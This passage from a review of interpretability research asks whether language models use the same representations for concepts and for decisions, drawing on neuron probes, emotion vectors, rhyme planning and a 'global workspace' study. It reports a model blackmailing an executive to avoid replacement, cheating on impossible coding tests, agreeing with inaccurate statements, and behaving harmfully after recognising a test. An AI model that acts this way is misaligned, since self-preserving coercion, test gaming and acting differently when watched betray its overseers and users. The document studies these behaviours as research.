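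Over all layers, however, the average correlation between predicted and estimated changes was only 0.28, and it fell to 0.15 when the researchers included changes as small as 0.1. Using the probe's predictions to pick the best of four possible next paragraphs still gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% for a random pick. Here a concept-like estimate improved decisions, but an outside program made the choice, much as in the agent of Grimaud and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

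### Whether a selected set holds up

All these results depend on having selected the right neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such a selection is. Gao and colleagues (2025) had reported that a very small set of neurons predicts when a language model will make up an answer, and helps to cause it. Cavus and colleagues applied a stricter version of that selection to two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical variant MedGemma, using three question sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches).

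The models answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only questions with ten right answers or none. They then trained a linear probe on all 348,160 neurons with an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values and so drives most weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights, never more than ten, are the "hallucination neurons". For Gemma, they predicted hallucinations well on TriviaQA (AUC 0.81) and BioASQ (0.97), but less well on NQ-Open (0.63).

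Silencing the neurons reduced accuracy only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues describe these as significant effects that random neurons do not reproduce. But their test compares silencing the selected neurons with no intervention, and silencing random neurons also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, to 48.2%. More than half of the drop on TriviaQA may therefore be unrelated to which neurons were selected. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both cases, so the effect looks more like general disturbance than control over hallucination.

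The selected neurons were also far from unique. An L1 penalty picks almost arbitrarily between neurons that carry the same information. If two neurons always have the same activity, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) give identical predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2. An *L2 penalty*, which charges for squared weights, costs 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it spreads the weight over both. Cavus and colleagues used this difference as one of several checks on Gemma:

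| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Neurons with a close substitute outside the set (correlation above 0.7) | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between sets from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the set also ranked highest with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The sets also were not very consistent across tasks. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce from so many candidates, but TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared only one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a probe trained on any one set of questions predicted hallucinations on the other two better than chance. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though it shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe. Its yes/no classifications were only 54% accurate, averaged over the two classes, so its ranking carried over to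 the new questions much better than its cutoff did.

Two sets of neurons that both track hallucination in the same model had no overlap. If a researcher had labelled one set "concept" and the other "decision", the lack of overlap would have looked like proof of separate mechanisms. When neurons are selected this way, low overlap between a concept's neurons and a decision's neurons is therefore weak evidence of separation, unless the researcher also checks whether the neurons in each set have close substitutes in the other.

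Average precision is less exposed to the problem because it scores each neuron separately, so two neurons with nearly the same activity both get into the set. Liu and colleagues drew their comparison prompts several times and found that the selected neurons changed little. Harada and Hamada used the same kind of score but had only 12 statements per trait to rank, so chance could have affected their selection more.

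Some sets of neurons selected on one task also affect performance on others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons on some tasks and ablated them on others. Ablating neurons for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.0%. The same test lowered accuracy by 16.0% for physical reasoning, about four times the effect of those neurons on tasks from other domains, and by 7.9% for social reasoning. Removing neurons needed for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while removing physical-reasoning neurons did the reverse. Each kind of task involves both understanding a problem and settling on an answer, so concepts and decisions could still share neurons within each kind.

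## Emotion concepts and planned words in language models

The best evidence that a language model uses the same representation for a concept and in its decisions is about directions and learned features rather than single neurons. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For example, a direction for desperation is active when Claude reads about a desperate person, and it also makes Claude more likely to blackmail someone.

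### One direction for a character's emotion and the model's choice

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then fed the stories back to the model, recorded its activity and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion. Each pattern, which they call an *emotion vector*, is a direction in the model's activity.

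The researchers tested whether vectors extracted from stories track more than emotional words. In their prompts, a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose changes. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model replies, and the "calm" vector becomes less active. Because no emotional word changes between the prompts, the vectors must depend on what the dose means for the user.

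The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is writing or about to write. In the middle of a story this is the character's emotion, and at the end it may be the assistant's again. Anthropic's explanation is that a model first learns to predict human writing, which requires representing emotions because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Later training teaches it to play an assistant, another character for which it can use the same representations.

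The blackmail test shows both uses in one run. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first becomes active when the model reads an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet. It becomes active again when the model, writing as Alex, reasons about how little time is left and decides on blackmail. Its activation returns to normal when the model resumes sending ordinary emails.

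An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs over a set of similar scenarios. (The released version rarely does.) Steering changed this behaviour:

| Change to the activity | Effect on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Less "calm" | Extreme replies that choose blackmail |
| Moderately more "anger" | More blackmail |
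| Much more "anger" | Tells the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

So the vector that represents the executive's desperation also shifts the model's own choice. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors move the blackmail rate in opposite directions, which general disturbance can't explain. Reducing nervousness made blackmail more common, so the effects don't follow a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant. Nicole Rust points out in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* that the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model agree with inaccurate statements, so the "calm" vector isn't simply a direction for good behaviour either.

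The "desperate" vector peaks around the time the model decides, but it is unlikely to be a decision variable. It seems to represent a concept that decisions depend on but that is separate from them. In one coding task, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The vector rose after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. In another session, the vector became active when the model noticed that it had used much of its token budget, and the model then reasoned that it should be efficient and continued working. The vector can therefore be active without any misconduct, and in the executive's email it was active before the model had anything to decide.

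If a model uses one direction for both other people's emotions and its own choices, reading about someone desperate might push it towards desperate acts. The steering experiments don't establish this, because adding a vector may have a much larger effect than reading an email. A direct test would keep the affair and the deadline the same and change only how desperate the executive sounds.

Emotion vectors also affect milder choices. The researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. It tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option raised its preference for that option. This effect is more specific than the change in blackmail because it applied to the option the researchers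 had targeted. In this experiment, the vectors behave a little like the critic in an actor-critic agent.

An emotion concept can also affect a model's decisions without showing in its language. On coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, adding the concept "desperate" and reducing "calm" each made cheating more common, by about the same amount. Reducing "calm" also led the model to write outbursts in capital letters, but when "desperate" was added, its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone judging its state from the text would have missed the cause.

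Rust concludes that the vectors are more than a trivial by-product of words that often occur together, such as "rainy day" and "sad", because activating them artificially changes what the model does. She is less happy with the word "emotion", which suggests an inner experience, although she admits that better words are hard to find. She compares it to "memory", which people use for laptops without supposing that laptops remember as humans do. Anthropic similarly uses "desperate" to mean a measurable pattern that affects behaviour, and doesn't claim that the model feels anything. The Luo Lab at Stanford thinks the experiments support a kind of psychiatric monitoring for language models, but calls it debatable whether they can teach us about emotion in biological brains. These disagreements don't affect the evidence for sharing, which concerns only what activates a direction and what the direction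 changes.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Desperation influences a choice between actions, whereas a planned word is itself the choice. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what the network's neurons compute with a large set of learned features. In their main example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "rabbit":

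1. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active.
2. The "rabbit" features promote a group of features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a".
3. The model writes "like", which prepares for the rhyme, and ends the line with "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it to fit. In a larger test, they took 25 random poems and injected the features for either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and often restructured the whole line to fit it. A poem about moonlight that would have ended in "night" ended in "the meadow's verdant green" instead. In the main example, the intervention had an effect only when applied at the line break.

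At the line break, the "rabbit" features select an output, so they are part of a decision, and they are probably concept features too. Researchers label such features largely by the texts that activate them, so a "rabbit" feature should also respond when the model reads about a rabbit. In one of the poems, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represent something about the animal as well as the word. If so, the same feature represents what is in the text at one token and what the model is about to write at another. This is a stronger case of sharing than the planned pushes in Sokoban, which also counted as both concept and decision. That concept was about the agent's own future, while a rabbit exists independently of what the model writes.

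The same study found a similar double use in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku processes "4 + 5", certain features push it by default towards answering "9". When it processes "(4 + 5) × 3", other features respond to the form of the expression, which shows that more steps follow, and the model uses the 9 as an input to the multiplication and correctly answers 27. One feature can thus push towards an answer in one context and supply an intermediate result in another, depending on the surrounding features.

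### How common planned words are

Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, linear probes could detect the coming rhyme in the activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers copied activity between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B used this information to produce the rhyme. In that model, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the first line's rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. In the other models, the information that probes detected at the line break did not drive the output, as was also the case with personality traits.

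*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a more positive result: in many models, steering could change the rhyme (for example, to a word ending in "-ight") or the answer to a question (such as "whale"). The two papers are compatible because steering shows that a model will follow an inserted plan, while copying the model's own activity tests whether the model normally stores a plan in that place and uses it. Copying is therefore the better test of whether a planned word is part of the model's usual decision.

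*What's the plan?* also cites evidence from written reasoning. When experimenters bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that rationalises that answer. The model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the explanation, so the decision can influence the reasons that appear to lead to it. This is only indirect evidence of planning, because it doesn't identify the representation that carries the answer while the model writes the explanation.

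*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, under which a model is planning only if one representation helps cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Predicting a rhyme in advance is not enough. Some models met this standard in a simple case, where features for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a", and ablating those features changed the output. On couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards particular words produced some planning, with more in larger models.

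Claude's "rabbit" features meet this standard because suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But features seem to serve as both concept and plan only in certain models and on certain tasks.

### A store that many computations read

A planned rhyme is an example of a concept that a model is ready to put into words but has not yet written. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts in general, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main idea came from *global workspace theory*, an account of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. A language model might benefit from a similar store, since it could write an intermediate result once, in a common format, for many later computations to use.

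To find the store, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model goes on to say. If h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the last layer for the same or a later token t′, they compute:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers token positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the weights that score each token at the end of the network gives one direction per token, called a *J-lens vector*. Activity at that layer along the vector for "orange" tends to make the model say "orange", now or later. Averaging matters because a direction could raise the score of "orange" in a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

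Only about 25 of these vectors are strongly active at a time. The *J-space* is everything that a combination of so few vectors can represent. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer.

The researchers tested whether these directions affect what the model reports by swapping one concept for another. In one trial, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The "Soccer" vector was active just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". After a swap with "Rugby", it said "Rugby". With invented numbers, suppose the stream is (5, 1, 7), where the first number is the amount of "Soccer", the second is the amount of "Rugby", and the third is everything else. The swap gives (1, 5, 7) and leaves the rest alone. (Real J-lens vectors are not at right angles, so the calculation has to allow for their overlap.)

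They then compared the J-space with the rest of the model's representation of the same concepts. They obtained a vector for each concept from prompts asking the model to talk about it, and split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The table shows how often a swap moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers:

| What the researchers swapped | Reached the top five |
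|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

The J-space contributes less at its natural size than these figures suggest, because the experiment scaled the parts of the concept vector inside and outside the J-space to the same size. The J-space part holds only about 6–7% of the vector's variance, so the outside part is naturally nearly four times as long. The last row partly reduces this problem, because it indicates that the outside part's small effect comes from changing the J-space.

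The result is also partly circular. The method selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so those directions should be better at changing which word it says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this. Evidence that the same directions affect things other than naming a word is therefore more informative.

One such experiment comes close to testing how concepts relate to decisions. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train its behaviour in uninterrupted situations, yet that behaviour improved. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in the J-space in those situations, and ablating these representations largely reversed the improvement. The words the model was ready to say about a situation therefore influenced its behaviour. In a separate safety test, the J-space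 sometimes contained words such as "fake", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test, and ablating them could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

Removing the J-space made complex internal reasoning harder, but the model could still write fluently and parse its input. Many decisions about the next word must therefore use other representations. In a further experiment on grammar, the model continued a passage that called for an adjective and produced one, although "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. The model used the concept both then and when asked which part of speech would come next, but the word appeared in the J-space only when the model had to name it.

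### How a store can serve a decision without becoming one

A concept in a common store does not have to push the model towards any particular output. In one experiment, researchers added the "lightning" vector while the model read a user message saying that someone might have implanted a thought in the model's activity. The model reported lightning only when it came to name the thought in its answer. So the vector made the concept available, and the later context determined when the concept affected the output.

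The same arrangement could link harm to refusal. Let harm be 1 if the store represents a request as harmful and 0 otherwise, and let question be 1 if the prompt asks whether the request could cause harm. Suppose two later neurons read the store, and f turns negative numbers into zero:

refusal neuron = f(harm − question)

"Certainly" neuron = f(harm + question − 1)

| Harm | Question | Refusal neuron | "Certainly" neuron |
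|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

A harmful request leads to a refusal, but the same request with the question appended leads to "Certainly", as in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test. Someone could weaken the refusal neuron's output without changing the model's representation of harm. Changing that representation in the store would affect both replies. The two neurons that read the store each combine a concept with the context and push towards an output, so some mixing is unavoidable in those neurons, as it was in Othello-GPT.

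In Claude, the contents of the store and the next word also occupy partly different layers. When the model had to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was among the strongest readings in the middle layers. In the last few layers, the readings changed to the rest of "crookedly", the word it was copying. This fits the gradual view, but the middle layers also hold planned and possible words, so it would be hard to find a depth at which concepts end and decisions begin.

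Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses the company invited from outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote one of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They are the best placed to judge the comparison with the brain because they helped develop the theory that inspired the study. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, and the study changed partly in response to their queries. Their commentary marks the passages that discuss findings made after their first draft. It is a useful review, though less independent than one by people who had no influence on the work.

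Gurnee and colleagues list several differences between language models and the brain. A language model has no obviously separate input processes, it shares information within a single pass through its layers instead of through loops, and it is unclear whether concepts compete for entry to the store in the abrupt way the theory describes. The lack of separate processes matters for Ruthenis's prediction of a world-model in its own module. A common format provides the pooling of information he expects, but not a boundary between the parts that hold concepts and the parts that act on them.

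The method has limits too. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss ones that need several words. Because it relies on an average, it may also misidentify a concept that has unusual effects in a particular context. Outsiders can try the method on an open model, as *J-Space*, an explanatory article published on Hugging Face, does with a small example. The article concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

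### Shared directions without shared neurons

None of these experiments shows that concepts and decisions share neurons, because different neurons can add the same direction to the residual stream. Suppose neuron A is active when the model reads the word "rabbit", and neuron B is active at a line break when the next line must rhyme with "grab it". If both have the output weights (1, 1), later layers receive the same signal from either one. The concept and the plan then share a direction but none of the neurons that produce it. This is the reverse of the earlier two-neuron example of harm and refusal.

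The answer also depends on how "neuron" is defined. Xu and colleagues used the term for the individual numbers in the residual stream. In that sense, a shared direction means shared neurons, because A and B both change the same two numbers, but it doesn't mean that A and B share neurons inside the layers.

Learned features such as those for "rabbit" are even less directly tied to neurons. A transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, so it could represent two different groups of neurons with one feature if they have the same effect, or split a single group between several features. The 70% success rate shows that the feature is a good way to influence the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which neurons produce that behaviour.

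To test whether a model uses the same neurons to read a word and to plan it, an experimenter could record the neurons in each layer when the model reads "rabbit" in ordinary text and when it plans "rabbit" at a line break, then compare the neurons most selective for the word in each case. Gemma-3-27B would suit this experiment because its weights are public and its rhymes depend on the activity at the line break.
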